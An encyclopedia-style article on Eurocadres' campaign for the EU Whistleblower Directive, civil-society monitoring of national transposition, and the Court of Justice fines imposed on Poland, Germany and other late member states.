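# Eurocadres and the monitoring of how EU member states transposed the Whistleblower Directive

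## The Directive and the campaign for it, 2016 to 2019

The Whistleblower Directive, formally Directive (EU) 2019/1937, is a 2019 European Union law that requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law they have come across through their work. An EU directive sets a result that states must achieve through their own national laws. All 27 had until 17 December 2021 to pass those laws, and most were late. Eurocadres, a European trade union body that had campaigned for the Directive, backed the EU Whistleblowing Monitor, a public website that tracked the national laws. The European Commission, which enforces EU law, took some of the late governments to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which fined them.

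### Eurocadres and the coalition

Eurocadres is short for the Council of European Professional and Managerial Staff. It developed under the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and speaks for the managers and professionals in ETUC's member unions. By its own count, they number almost six million; Eurofound, the EU's research agency for working conditions, recorded an older claim by Eurocadres of over five million. Eurofound notes that Eurocadres is one of three cross-industry confederations entitled to represent employees in the European social dialogue, the consultations and negotiations with employers that the EU treaties provide for. The other two are ETUC itself and CEC European Managers.

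Eurocadres, a managers' union, ties whistleblowing to professional ethics and to workers' need to speak up safely in *Eurocadres (Europe)*, a profile on the website of the Whistleblowing International Network, a charity based in Scotland. In its founding statement, which appears in industriAll Europe's *Platform statement*, the coalition treats whistleblower protection as a workers' rights issue in most cases, but also asks for protection for people who are not employees. Managers are often the people complained about, but Martin Jefflén, then president of Eurocadres, argued in WhistleblowerProtection.EU's *Change the whistleblower protection directive* (2019) that they cannot do their job if bad news does not reach them.

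The campaign came out of lobbying in 2014 and 2015 over a different law, the Trade Secrets Directive, which lets companies sue over the misuse of confidential information. Whistleblowing became the most debated part of that text, and the groups that wanted a separate law stayed together, according to Eurocadres' own history of the campaign, *Santa came early to whistleblowers. Now the work starts* (WhistleblowerProtection.EU, 2019). The final Trade Secrets Directive included an exception that denies companies redress against someone who revealed wrongdoing to protect the general public interest (The Brussels Times, *European parliament calls for legal protection to whistle-blowers*). In the summer of 2016 a Luxembourg court nevertheless convicted Antoine Deltour and Raphaël Halet, who had exposed the tax deals of multinationals in the "LuxLeaks" affair.

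Eurocadres hosted the first coalition meeting on 26 April 2016. Eurocadres (2016) reported that national unions, confederations and European trade union federations attended, along with representatives of parties in the European Parliament. The Greens outlined their own draft directive at the meeting and published it on 4 May.

At that point the obstacle was legal. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and Eurocadres recalls that the Commission was still arguing that no treaty article fitted. Reports from the time suggest that the Commission was already softening its position. Agence Europe's *Is Commission changing position on whistle-blowers directive?* (2016), dated 4 May, reported that a Commission official had caused surprise by appearing not to oppose a draft that the Greens/EFA group in the Parliament had written to answer the legal objection. On 6 July the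 Commission's vice-president, Jyrki Katainen, told the Parliament that the Commission was looking for a legal basis but was "not sure yet", as the European Federation of Journalists reported in *European Parliament calls for protection of whistleblowers* (2016). Evelyn Regner, a Socialist member, replied that it was a question of political will.

The EU eventually based the Directive on many treaty articles at once. A negotiating note of March 2019, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), lists eleven articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, plus one from the Euratom treaty on nuclear energy. They cover matters such as transport, public health, the environment and the internal market. The list omits Articles 153 and 157, on the protection of workers, so the Directive does not cover reports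 about working conditions as such, although trade unions had been the first to ask for the law.

The coalition went public on 17 October 2016 as WhistleblowerProtection.EU. Its press release lists 44 first signatories in the version in Support Antoine's *Whistleblowers need EU protection* (2016) and 48 in the version in EU Reporter's *Trade union and NGO coalition launch*. By the end of 2019 the coalition had 89 member unions and NGOs. It remained loosely organised, with a mailing list, regular meetings and a single jointly agreed text, and members lobbied organisation to organisation. WhistleblowerProtection.EU credits Transparency International with lobbying experience, and the Whistleblowing International Network (WIN) and the American Government Accountability Project with legal expertise. Eurocadres convened the group and ran its petitions with the campaign organisation WeMove.EU.

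Eurocadres also worked with some members on a template for answering the Commission's 2017 public consultation, and WeMove.EU circulated it widely. The Commission received 5,707 responses, and 99.4% of respondents agreed that whistleblowers should have protection. Given the template, that figure probably measures the coalition's reach as much as public opinion. A first petition collected 81,063 individual signatures in a year, and the organisers delivered it to the Commission's justice department in November 2017.

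### The dispute over internal reporting

The Commission published its proposal on 23 April 2018. Eurocadres called it a "surprisingly good start", according to *Trade Union Organisation Calls For Robust Whistleblower Directive* (Wahl, 2019), but one feature came to dominate the negotiations. To keep their protection, whistleblowers would normally have had to report through a dedicated channel inside their own organisation before going to a public authority, and could go to the press only as a last step.

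Jefflén argued against this in February 2019, saying it would give people accused of breaking the law early warning and time to destroy evidence or start legal proceedings against the whistleblower. The draft contained exceptions, but the whistleblower had to prove that one applied, and Jefflén expected this to put people off reporting at all. He also objected that the draft protected reports made through the dedicated channel but not reports to a line manager, which would make it safer for employees to bypass their managers than to talk to them. He warned that even an employee's call to their trade union for advice might count as public disclosure unless the text ruled that out.

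He did not dispute that most cases are best dealt with inside the organisation. By his account, studies found that 90% to 97% of whistleblowers report internally first. He argued that "a good principle can make a disastrous law", because a legal obligation to do so would add little for the large majority and would strip protection from the few with good reason to go elsewhere. The opposing argument, recorded in the Council's note, was that internal reports allow early correction of a problem and spare organisations unjustified damage to their reputation.

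*EP and Council Agree on Directive Protecting Whistleblowers* (Wahl, 2019) reports that most national governments, which negotiate EU laws through the Council, supported the obligation. Eurocadres' history describes its supporters as a blocking minority that included Germany and France. Belgium and Bulgaria had openly opposed the obligation. The Parliament, whose lead negotiator was the French Socialist Virginie Rozière, refused to accept it.

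A second petition by Eurocadres and WeMove.EU gathered 100,652 signatures in 29 days, according to Eurocadres' *Petition handed over supporting better whistleblower protection*. Signatures collected by three other groups brought the total to more than 280,000, and Rozière took them into the negotiations on 4 March 2019. Two days later, the member states' ambassadors gave the Council's negotiators more room to negotiate on reporting channels. Parliament and the Council reached agreement on the night of 11 to 12 March.

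The obligation to report internally first was dropped from the final text. Under Article 10 of *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a person may report internally first or go directly to an authority, with the same protection. Under Article 7, states need only encourage internal reporting where the organisation can deal with the breach effectively and the person believes there is no risk of retaliation.

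It is hard to say how much of this was the coalition's doing. Eurocadres' profile on the WIN site attributes the Directive's adoption largely to the platform's lobbying. Wahl, a researcher at a Max Planck institute who had no part in the campaign, credits the Parliament. Eurocadres' longer history is closer to Wahl's account. It puts the Parliament's resistance first and says outside pressure helped to turn a few governments, including the Dutch government after WIN had prompted a debate in the Dutch parliament. The dates in March are consistent with that account but don't prove it.

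The coalition got much less than it wanted on the breadth of the "public interest" that the law would cover. Wim Vandekerckhove of the University of Greenwich studied the coalition's mailing list from February 2017 to April 2019 for *Is It Freedom?* (2022), and concentrated on this issue and the order of reporting channels. WhistleblowerProtection.EU's *Half a decade of whistleblower directive advocacy* (2021) quotes him on both. Journalists also complained that people who go straight to the media are protected only under restrictive conditions, according to WhistleblowerProtection.EU's *Whistleblower Protection platform largely welcomes EU agreement* (2019).

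### What the Directive requires

The Directive sets minimum standards. States may give more protection, but under Article 25 they may not use the Directive as grounds for reducing existing protection. It covers breaches of EU law in listed fields: public procurement, financial services and money laundering, product safety, transport safety, the environment, nuclear safety, food safety and animal welfare, public health, consumer protection, and data protection and network security. It also covers fraud against the EU budget and breaches of internal market rules, including those on competition, state aid and certain corporate tax arrangements. An act that defeats the purpose of a rule can count as a breach even if it is lawful.

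A nurse who reports a breach of purely national law has no claim under the Directive unless her country chose to extend its own act to cover such breaches, and she may have no way of knowing whether her case is covered. In December 2019, Eurocadres therefore urged governments to include breaches of national law as a minimum, and to add working conditions, non-discrimination and occupational health and safety. It also wanted an explicit right to trade union advice and representation, since the Directive only leaves existing national rules on consulting unions unchanged.

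Besides employees, the Directive can protect self-employed people, shareholders, volunteers, trainees, contractors' staff, former workers and job applicants, as well as colleagues or relatives who might face retaliation because of the report. The person reporting must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when they reported it. People who make an honest mistake remain protected, but states must penalise those who knowingly report false information.

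Private organisations with 50 or more workers must set up an internal reporting channel. Public bodies must do the same, though states may exempt small municipalities and other public bodies with fewer than 50 workers. Whoever runs the channel must acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up diligently and, within three months of the acknowledgment, tell the person who made it what is being done about it. States must also designate outside authorities to receive reports. These authorities have the same seven days to acknowledge a report, and three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. People who go public are protected if an authority has failed to act in time, or if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. They are also protected if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little chance of success,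 for instance because the authority may be colluding with the wrongdoer.

Those who handle a report may not reveal the reporter's identity to anyone other than authorised staff without the reporter's explicit consent, unless the law requires disclosure in an investigation or court case and disclosure is necessary and proportionate. Article 19 bans all forms of retaliation and lists many examples, including dismissal, demotion, blacklisting across an industry and referral to a psychiatrist.

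That ban gets much of its force from the rule on proof in Article 21(5). An employer who wants to get rid of a whistleblower will rarely write down the reason, so a worker who had to prove the motive would usually lose. Under the Directive, the worker has to establish that he or she made a report and then suffered a detriment. The court must then presume that the detriment was retaliation, and the employer must prove that the measure was based on duly justified grounds.

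The Directive entered into force on 16 December 2019. Member states had until 17 December 2021 to transpose it into national law, but could wait until 17 December 2023 to require private firms with 50 to 249 workers to set up internal reporting channels. The later deadline was meant to ease the burden on smaller businesses.

### Transposition and the infringement procedure

Transposition is the adoption of national law that gives effect to a directive. Each state must also notify the Commission by formally sending it the text of its transposing laws. Those laws conform if they carry over the Directive's provisions completely and correctly. A state can pass and notify a whistleblower act that does not conform, for example because it leaves the burden of proof on the worker.

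If a state does not meet its obligations, the Commission can open an infringement procedure. It first sends a letter of formal notice asking the government to explain itself, usually within two months, according to the European Commission's *Stages of an infringement procedure*. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission may send a reasoned opinion, a formal demand to comply by a set date. It can then refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In the Court's *Commission v Germany* (2025), the Commission sent the letter in January 2022 and the reasoned opinion in July 2022, and referred the case in March 2023. The Court decides whether there was a breach based on the situation when the reasoned opinion's deadline expired. A law passed later does not undo the breach, though it can reduce the fine.

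A first judgment normally carries no fine. The Court declares that the state has broken EU law, and the Commission goes back to the Court to propose a financial sanction only if the state then fails to comply, as the European Commission's *Financial sanctions* explains. A government could therefore ignore a directive for years without being fined.

Article 260(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union closes that gap for one kind of breach. If a state has failed to notify measures transposing a directive adopted under the EU's legislative procedure, the Commission may ask for a financial sanction when it first refers the case, and the Court may impose one in its first judgment. The sanction can be a lump sum for the duration of the breach or a penalty payment for each further day. In *Commission v Germany*, the Court says the rule is meant to push states to quickly end a breach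 that would otherwise tend to persist, and to make the procedure for fining them simpler and faster. The Court may impose less than the Commission requests, but not more.

The shortcut also covers a state that has notified laws for only some of the Directive's provisions. If a state has notified a law for every provision but transposed some incorrectly, the Commission must take the ordinary route, which requires a second judgment before the state pays anything.

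## Tracking national laws before and at the deadline, 2020 to early 2022

The Commission could not open a procedure for late transposition until the deadline had passed. In the two years before the deadline, people who wanted to know what their government was doing about the Directive depended on what ministries chose to publish, and some published nothing. WIN, with Eurocadres and other partners, tried to provide the missing information on a public website.

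### The Meter and the Monitor

WIN launched the EU Whistleblowing Meter on 23 June 2020 to follow transposition in all 27 member states. Volunteer "country editors" would document what each government did and whether it consulted openly. The launch press release, WhistleblowerProtection.EU's *EU Whistleblowing Meter Launched to Monitor Transposition of EU Directive on Whistleblowing* (2020), includes statements from Eurocadres and Transparency International EU. In it, Jefflén said Eurocadres was joining WIN to help unions and other coalition members push for protection well beyond the minimum. On 3 June 2021 the three organisations announced a replacement, the EU Whistleblowing Monitor, in WhistleblowerProtection.EU's *New civil society monitor on the EU Whistleblowing Directive* (2021). The Meter went offline, and links to it now lead to the Monitor.

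Eurocadres was a launch partner in the EU Whistleblowing Monitor, which WIN built and ran, though accounts of Eurocadres' share in the work differ a little. Eurocadres' *EU Whistleblowing Meter monitors transposition process* lists WIN, Eurocadres and Transparency International EU under "Run by". According to an early About page on the site, WIN created it and hosted it with Transparency International's Irish chapter, and two of WIN's staff, Ida Nowers and Ed Haswell, maintained it. Nayla Glaise, by then president of Eurocadres, sat on the four-person steering group and also convened the WhistleblowerProtection.EU coalition. Jefflén was the volunteer editor for Sweden.

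A country page was essentially a dated list of events. EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Denmark* begins with an entry for 17 June 2020 that reports no known progress. Later entries record a delay caused by the pandemic, a government idea to extend protection to reports of sexual harassment at work, a public consultation that opened in February 2021 and a law adopted that June. EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Denmark adopts new whistleblowing law* cites a Danish legal database and records that the law would take effect on 17 December 2021, with some provisions for employers of 50 to 249 people delayed until 2023.

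According to the launch announcement, there were over 30 country editors, all unpaid. The early About page names 27, with two for Croatia, none for Denmark and one for every other member state. WhistleblowerProtection.EU acknowledged that many editors were also campaigning for stronger laws in their own countries, so they were well informed but not neutral.

After the deadline the EU Whistleblowing Monitor sorted states under four labels:

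- "Not Started" covered states with no known steps, and also states on which the site had no information.
- "Delayed" covered everything from a first working group to a bill before parliament.
- "Law Adopted" meant that a state had passed a law, even if the law was not yet in force or still needed further regulations.
- "Transposed" meant that the government had notified its measures to the Commission and that their compatibility with the Directive's minimum standards had been confirmed. The definition does not say by whom.

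The label "transposed" changed meaning during 2021. When Denmark passed its law, EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *June 2021 Round-up* (2021) called it the first and only "transposed" country. By 7 December Sweden and Portugal had also passed laws, but Whistleblowing International Network's *November 2021 Roundup* (2021) cautioned that adopting a law did not mean a country had fully transposed the directive. Denmark's status therefore appears to fall between the two roundups, although its law had not changed.

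The label "Not Started" was also ambiguous, since it could mean that a government had done nothing or that it had not disclosed its work. The site could be out of date for some states, as its disclaimer warned. The December roundup lists at least 23 states in progress, three not started and three with adopted laws, which adds up to at least 29, although the EU has 27 member states. The definitions page gives the wrong number and adoption date for the Directive. The dated entries with named sources are more reliable evidence than the labels and totals.

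### The progress report of March 2021

In March 2021 Transparency International and WIN used the same network to rank governments by their progress. *Are EU Governments Taking Whistleblower Protection Seriously?* (Terracol, 2021) drew on national experts, the Meter and online research. Marie Terracol worked for Transparency International, and Nowers and WIN's director, Anna Myers, contributed. Eurocadres neither wrote nor published the paper, though some of the experts came from the same union circles. The expert for Finland, Miia Kannisto, was chief legal adviser at Akava, a Finnish confederation of unions for professionals and managers, and was also Finnish editor of the Meter's successor.

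Terracol looked for three outputs: a draft bill circulated outside government, a formal consultation, and a bill introduced in parliament. A state with none of these by 17 February 2021, ten months before the deadline, had made "minimal or no progress". One output counted as limited progress, two as moderate, and all three as substantive.

Eighteen of the 27 states had made minimal or no progress. Denmark, Estonia, France, Ireland and Spain had made limited progress, and Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden had made moderate progress. Only the Czech Republic reached the top category, having introduced a bill in parliament on 9 February. States that already had a comprehensive whistleblower law did somewhat better, as six of those 11 had made minimal or no progress, compared with 12 of the other 16.

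The cut-off date affected the results slightly. Romania published a draft and opened a consultation on 5 March, too late to move it out of the bottom group. The criteria had a larger effect, because they gave no credit for work that governments had not made public. German ministries had reportedly been discussing a draft since December 2020, but nobody outside government had received it, so Germany scored nothing. Terracol could not tell whether Hungary and Slovakia had begun work.

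Terracol favoured open lawmaking, arguing that laws written without the people who must use them tend to fail in practice. The drafting groups in Bulgaria and Greece had no trade union members. Consultation periods ranged from two weeks in Latvia to 15 weeks in Sweden, where the government published an 800-page report with its draft. When the Dutch draft was criticised, an official said changing it was "unfortunately impossible" in the time left, but the ministry later took up at least one of the criticisms.

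The ranking was a poor predictor of which countries would meet the deadline. Nowers updated it in WhistleblowerProtection.EU's *Progress update* (2021), which was posted in June although its figures are dated July. The bottom group had shrunk to 14, and Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden had joined the Czech Republic at the top. Of those four, only Sweden passed a law by the deadline. The Czech bill had to pass before the October elections, and by December the country was again among those with only a draft. Portugal, Malta and Lithuania had all been in the bottom group in February but passed laws in time. Malta passed its law within weeks of publishing the bill and without consulting anyone, the kind of rush Terracol had warned against.

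### What Eurocadres wanted in the national laws

Eurocadres was more concerned with what the laws would contain. In April 2021 its head of EU affairs, Janina Mackiewicz, made six requests of governments in WhistleblowerProtection.EU's *EU whistleblowing provisions need adjustments in member states* (2021). The first two repeated and extended Eurocadres' requests from December 2019.

The first was to cover breaches of national law in every field. Mackiewicz gave the example of a hospital where bad working conditions or a lack of resources lead to wrongdoing. A worker there could not easily tell whether the wrongdoing concerned public health, which the Directive covers, or working conditions, which it does not.

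The second was to secure union rights. Besides the rights to advice and representation that Eurocadres had already asked for, Mackiewicz wanted protection for unions that carry a report themselves. She also wanted union representatives to be able to receive reports inside an organisation. She reasoned that unions already bargain collectively with employers and should negotiate whistleblowing procedures too.

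Third, national laws should state that reports to a line manager or the human resources department count. In 2019, Jefflén had complained about this gap in the draft Directive, and Eurocadres still thought the final text unclear. Telling a superior is an easy first step for most workers, and a clear rule would make it safe.

The fourth request concerned how whistleblowers obtain documents. The Directive shields them from liability for obtaining information unless doing so was a separate criminal offence, and national law defines such offences. A state that defined them broadly enough could therefore protect a whistleblower for reporting but still prosecute them for copying the evidence. Mackiewicz pointed out that the LuxLeaks disclosures depended on documents copied "unlawfully".

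The fifth was to define reasonable belief, since the Directive does not say what makes a whistleblower's grounds reasonable. Mackiewicz suggested a test from American case law, under which a belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer with similar knowledge, training and background could share it.

The last request concerned the burden of proof. The binding Article 21(5) requires employers to show only "duly justified grounds", whereas the Directive's preamble requires them to prove that the harm had nothing to do with the report. Mackiewicz feared that employers could satisfy the article with any reason they could find, such as lateness they had tolerated for years. The European Commission later took the stricter view in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)269* (2024), which describes the article as requiring proof that the measure was "not linked in any way" to the report. That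 supports Eurocadres' reading of the intention and also suggests that the wording needed clarifying.

### Guidance and research from Eurocadres

Eurocadres' own publications from this period are guidance and research, and none of them scores or ranks countries. Its list of *publications in Whistleblowing* has three items from 2020 to 2022 and one from 2018 that argues for an EU law.

The first, Eurocadres' *Whistleblowing Toolkit*, dates from December 2020. According to Eurocadres, it came out of a Commission-financed project with Protect, a British charity that advises workers on whistleblowing. It explains the Directive and the role of unions, then covers workplace policies, training for managers, and five questions a manager should ask when someone raises a concern.

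The second is a guide by Vigjilenca Abazi of Maastricht University, which Eurocadres launched in June 2021 and added to the publications list in September. *Internal Whistleblowing Channels and the role of Trade Unions* compares three ways to run an internal channel. A single designated person may suit a small firm, but with few staff it is easier to guess who made the report. A larger organisation can set up a dedicated office, which Abazi wants kept separate from human resources. An outside hotline costs between €2,000 and €7,000, and the employer remains responsible for how reports are handled. The guide also sets out what unions can do, from giving confidential advice to making the report themselves so that no individual is exposed. Its suggestions for national law overlap with Eurocadres' requests on scope and unions, and it also recommends equal treatment for anonymous reports.

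The third is the same project's research report, Abazi (2021), in *Whistleblowing in European companies*. It is dated October 2021, and Eurocadres posted it in April 2022. Abazi had planned face-to-face interviews for the second half of 2020, but the pandemic prevented them, so she used an online questionnaire in four languages, with both closed and open questions. Representatives of employers and workers responded from nine countries: Austria, Belgium, Finland, France, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Attempts to reach people in Germany, Greece, Estonia, Hungary and Poland failed, and Abazi supplemented the responses with published studies and the project's webinars.

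Abazi found that relations between employers and unions varied so much that no single type of reporting channel would work everywhere. In some states unions were too weak to play an active part. Respondents disagreed about outside hotlines, and Abazi concluded that a hotline alone does not meet an employer's legal duties, because someone still has to act on the reports. The report does not say how many people answered and has no questionnaire responses from Germany or any eastern member state, so it is more useful as informed advice than as a survey of European workplaces.

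Abazi also wrote that only Denmark had adopted a law by 1 October 2021, citing the Meter, which the Monitor had replaced four months earlier. But according to Transparency International, Sweden had passed its law in September. A later training project produced an online course for union representatives and training material that Eurocadres' *New online tool on whistleblowing for trade unions* calls a "transposition toolkit".

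### How many states met the deadline?

Published counts of the states that met the deadline range from three to eight. Terracol explained that once the deadline had passed, a person could in some cases rely on the Directive directly against the state, but not against a private employer. An employee of a private company in a state that missed it therefore had to wait for the national law.

On the deadline, 17 December 2021, Terracol and Nowers counted five states that had adopted new laws (*Are EU countries failing to protect whistleblowers?*, 2021). According to the Commission's 2024 report, three had "adopted and notified complete transposition measures". The table shows the adoption dates from Terracol and Nowers alongside the Commission's record of notification.

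| State | Law adopted | Complete transposition notified |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | June 2021 | 2022 |
| Sweden | September 2021 | By the deadline |
| Portugal | November 2021 | By the deadline |
| Malta | Week of the deadline | By the deadline |
| Lithuania | Week of the deadline | 2022 |

The two counts are compatible because the European Commission counts only states that had also notified it of laws covering the whole Directive. The Commission does not say whether Denmark and Lithuania had sent it nothing by the deadline or only part of what it needed, and it gives no total for partial notifications.

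Neither count depends on whether a law was in force. Denmark was late by the Commission's test, even though its law took effect on the day of the deadline. Portugal was on time with a law that would take effect six months after publication. The counts also do not measure whether the laws conform to the directive. Terracol and Nowers thought it was too early to call any state "transposed" because the Commission had not yet checked the laws.

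A later entry on the Czech Republic, EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *EU Commission makes CJEU referral for transposition failure*, states that eight countries adopted legislation in time, but does not name them. This is hard to reconcile with the three adoptions in WIN's own roundup ten days before the deadline and the two that followed. The number may be a mix-up with later adoptions. *EU countries continue to fail whistleblowers* (Terracol and Nowers, 2022) repeated the count of five and added that eight more states had adopted laws in the year since. The Commission also lists eight states that notified complete transposition during 2022. *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* (Nowers, 2026) gives a count of four, also without naming the countries.

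The best evidence is that five member states had adopted laws by the deadline and three had notified the Commission of complete transposition. Only notification had legal consequences. In January 2022 the Commission opened infringement procedures against the 24 states that had not notified complete transposition, including Denmark and Lithuania. It opened none against Portugal, although Terracol and Nowers had already pointed out that Portugal's new law restricted direct reports to the authorities, which the Directive does not allow.

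## Infringement letters, referrals and fines, 2022 to 2025

The Commission sent letters of formal notice to 24 states in January 2022. It eventually took six of them to Court over late transposition, and the Court fined all six.

Germany and Estonia, two of the six, never denied being late. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Germany*, Germany replied in March and May 2022 that its laws were in preparation. According to the court's *Commission v Estonia* (2025), the Estonian government answered that a bill was before parliament and would become law on 1 June 2022. The law took effect more than two years after that date.

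### From letters to referrals

On 15 July 2022 the Commission sent reasoned opinions to 15 states. *15 Member States Have Not Transposed Whistleblower's Directive* (Wahl, 2022) lists them as Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The Commission sent reasoned opinions to four more states in September, according to *La Commissione europea decide di deferire 8 Stati membri* (European Commission, 2023), which does not name the four.

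The opinions gave governments two months. Germany obtained an extension to 15 December 2022 and told the Commission it would complete the adoption of its law on 10 February 2023. The Bundestag, the lower house, passed the bill on 16 December, a day after the extended deadline. The Bundesrat, which represents the regional governments, then rejected it, and the two chambers did not reach a compromise until May. Poland told the Commission it would publish its law in January 2023, then in August 2023, and missed both dates.

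On 15 February 2023 the Commission decided to refer eight states to the Court because their replies were unsatisfactory. *Referral of 8 Member States to CJEU Over Protection of Whistleblowers* (Pingen, 2023) lists them as the Czech Republic, Germany, Estonia, Spain, Italy, Luxembourg, Hungary and Poland. All eight had received reasoned opinions in July 2022.

Only six of these cases reached the Court. The Commission brought the German and Estonian actions on 14 March 2023 and dates all six referrals to that month. It has not publicly explained why it left out Spain and Italy, but the likely reason is that both notified complete transposition between the February decision and the March actions. The Commission records both notifications under 2023 but gives no exact dates. The Czech Republic, Germany, Hungary and Luxembourg also notified that year, but their cases continued, so notifying after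 the action had begun did not prevent a fine.

### The pace of transposition

According to the European Commission's *Implementation and application of Directive 2019/1937* (2024), eight member states notified complete transposition in 2022 and 13 in 2023.

| Complete transposition notified | States |
|---|---|
| By 17 December 2021 | Malta, Portugal, Sweden |
| 2022 | Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, France, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania |
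| 2023 | Austria, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain |
| Not listed | Belgium, Estonia, Poland |

These dates are the ones governments declared, and the Commission did not always agree that they had finished. The Commission lists Germany under 2023 but told the Court that Germany completed transposition only on 19 July 2024. Austria, Greece, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Slovakia also appear in the table, but in July 2024 the Commission still had procedures open against all five and against Belgium.

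Estonia and Poland also missed the later deadline of 17 December 2023 for reporting channels in firms with 50 to 249 workers. On 25 January 2024 the Commission sent both countries new letters of formal notice about those firms. Neither country had notified the Commission of any measure under the Directive, according to the European Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives* (2024).

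Estonia adopted its law in May 2024, and it took effect in September. According to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor, Estonia was the second to last of the 27 member states to adopt legislation. Poland was last, with an act dated 14 June 2024, about two and a half years after the original deadline.

### How the Commission calculated the fines it wanted

The Commission used guidelines that it had published in January 2023. For a lump sum, it multiplies four numbers:

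- The flat rate is €1,000 a day and is the same for every state.
- The coefficient for seriousness runs from 1 to 20. The Commission always used 10 when a state had notified nothing, whatever the directive was about, and a lower number when only part was missing.
- The "n" factor stands for the state's capacity to pay. It was 6.16 for Germany and 0.06 for Estonia.
- The number of days runs from the day after the transposition deadline until the breach ends, or until the judgment if it has not ended.

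The "n" factor combines a state's economic output (GDP) and its population, each compared with the average for member states. GDP has twice the weight:

n = (GDP ÷ average GDP)^(2/3) × (population ÷ average population)^(1/3)

For Germany, multiplying the first three numbers (€1,000 × 10 × 6.16) gave €61,600 a day. The Commission applied that rate until the federal whistleblower act came into force on 2 July 2023, then reduced the coefficient for seriousness to 1 because only part of the Directive was still missing. The German regions, or Länder, legislate on internal reporting channels in municipalities, and in October 2023 the Commission found that 12 regions had not yet done so. The Commission received the last regional law on 19 July 2024.

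| Period | Seriousness | Daily amount | Days | Lump sum requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2021 to 1 July 2023 | 10 | €61,600 | 561 | €34,557,600 |
| 2 July 2023 to 18 July 2024 | 1 | €6,160 | 382 | €2,353,120 |
| Total | | | 943 | €36,910,720 |

The guidelines also set a minimum lump sum for each state, which for Germany was €17,248,000. Germany's delay took it well past that.

A penalty payment starts from a higher flat rate of €3,000 a day. The Commission also multiplies this rate by a duration coefficient, which rises by 0.1 for each month of delay, up to a maximum of 3. In March 2023 the Commission counted 13 months of delay and used a coefficient of 1.3, so it first requested €240,240 a day against Germany. It cut this to €24,024 a day after the federal act came into force and withdrew the request once the regional laws were complete.

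### The judgment against Poland

The Court decided the Polish case, C-147/23, first, on 25 April 2024. It had suspended the German and Estonian cases until that judgment, and it later applied the same reasoning to both. It ordered Poland to pay a lump sum of €7 million, plus €40,000 for each day the breach continued after the judgment. An advocate general, who gives the Court an independent opinion before it rules, had proposed about €7.1 million and €34,000 a day, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *CJEU Advocate issues opinion on Polish transposition failure*.

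Poland blamed its delay on the COVID-19 pandemic and the arrival of refugees from Ukraine. In its case-law digest, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepts that these events were abnormal, unforeseeable and beyond Poland's control. But Poland had not told the Commission about the difficulties in good time, and the Court thought they could have had only an indirect effect on the legislation. Poland also still had no law almost a year after the deadline in the reasoned opinion.

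Poland also argued that some of its existing laws already met parts of the Directive. The Court replied that provisions scattered across the legal system, without clear and specific rules on whistleblowers, were an obstacle to effective protection. The Court gave Poland no credit for cooperating with the Commission, because Poland had missed the dates it had announced.

The Commission won the case, but the Court rejected two parts of its formula. The first was the automatic coefficient of 10, which the Commission had defended as equal treatment of member states. The Court held that the harm done by a missing law depends on the directive and the country, so the Commission must assess the consequences case by case. This did not help Poland much. The Court made its own assessment and still found the failure "particularly serious", since people who know of a breach are unlikely to report it if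 the law does not protect them from retaliation.

The second was the use of population in the "n" factor. A large population does not necessarily give a state a greater capacity to pay, and the Court held that the Commission could not use population in this way to measure that capacity. This matters most for populous countries with below-average income per head, such as Poland, because including population raises their "n" factor above what GDP alone would give.

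There appears to be no public total for the daily penalties that Poland paid. The judgment came on 25 April 2024 and the Polish act on 14 June, 50 days later, so at €40,000 a day the penalties came to roughly €2 million at least. The total is probably higher, since the breach ended only when Poland had brought its law into force and notified the Commission.

The bill was already before the Polish parliament when the Court ruled. Marta Kozak-Maśnicka, a doctoral researcher in labour law at the University of Warsaw, expected the judgment to speed it through with few changes. She told the EU Whistleblowing Monitor, for its article *ECJ fines Poland for failing to implement EU Directive on Whistleblowing*, that improvements would more likely come two to three years later, after an evaluation of the new law.

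### Why Germany paid €34 million

Germany explained its delay by saying that it had no uniform system of whistleblower protection and wanted to build one that went further than the Directive. It argued that the law needed careful preparation because the new reporting channels would be costly for business. It also cited the 2021 election, which had halted legislative work from that June, and the Bundesrat's later rejection of the bill. The Court applied its settled rule that a state cannot use its domestic circumstances to excuse late transposition. It added that the EU legislature had considered two years enough.

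Germany also argued that the missing regional laws did not matter because municipal employees could report to the federal authorities instead. If the Court had agreed, the breach would have ended on 2 July 2023. But the Directive also requires internal channels in public bodies, and the Court noted that the EU legislature considered internal reporting important. It therefore found that the breach had lasted more than two and a half years, until 18 July 2024.

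Germany's first argument against the amount of the fine was that the Commission had wrongly used its 2023 guidelines, which did not exist when the deadline in its reasoned opinion expired in December 2022. The Court held that this deadline determines whether there was a breach, but that the rules in force when the Commission brings the case apply to the fine.

Germany then challenged the automatic coefficient of 10 and asked for 3 at most. It pointed out that it had adopted the federal act before the written procedure ended, and that the later deadline for medium-sized firms had not yet passed when it filed its defence. The Court rejected both points as grounds for a reduction, because only cooperation that shows an intention to comply as quickly as possible can count in a state's favour, and the case did not concern the rule on medium-sized firms.

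The Court did agree that the Commission had not justified the coefficient. In September 2024, five months after the Polish judgment, the Commission had updated its request but kept the coefficient of 10 for the first period, without specifically assessing the harm done by Germany's delay. The Court nevertheless treated the failure as particularly serious, for the reasons it had given in the Polish case. It again disregarded population and looked at Germany's average GDP over the previous three years.

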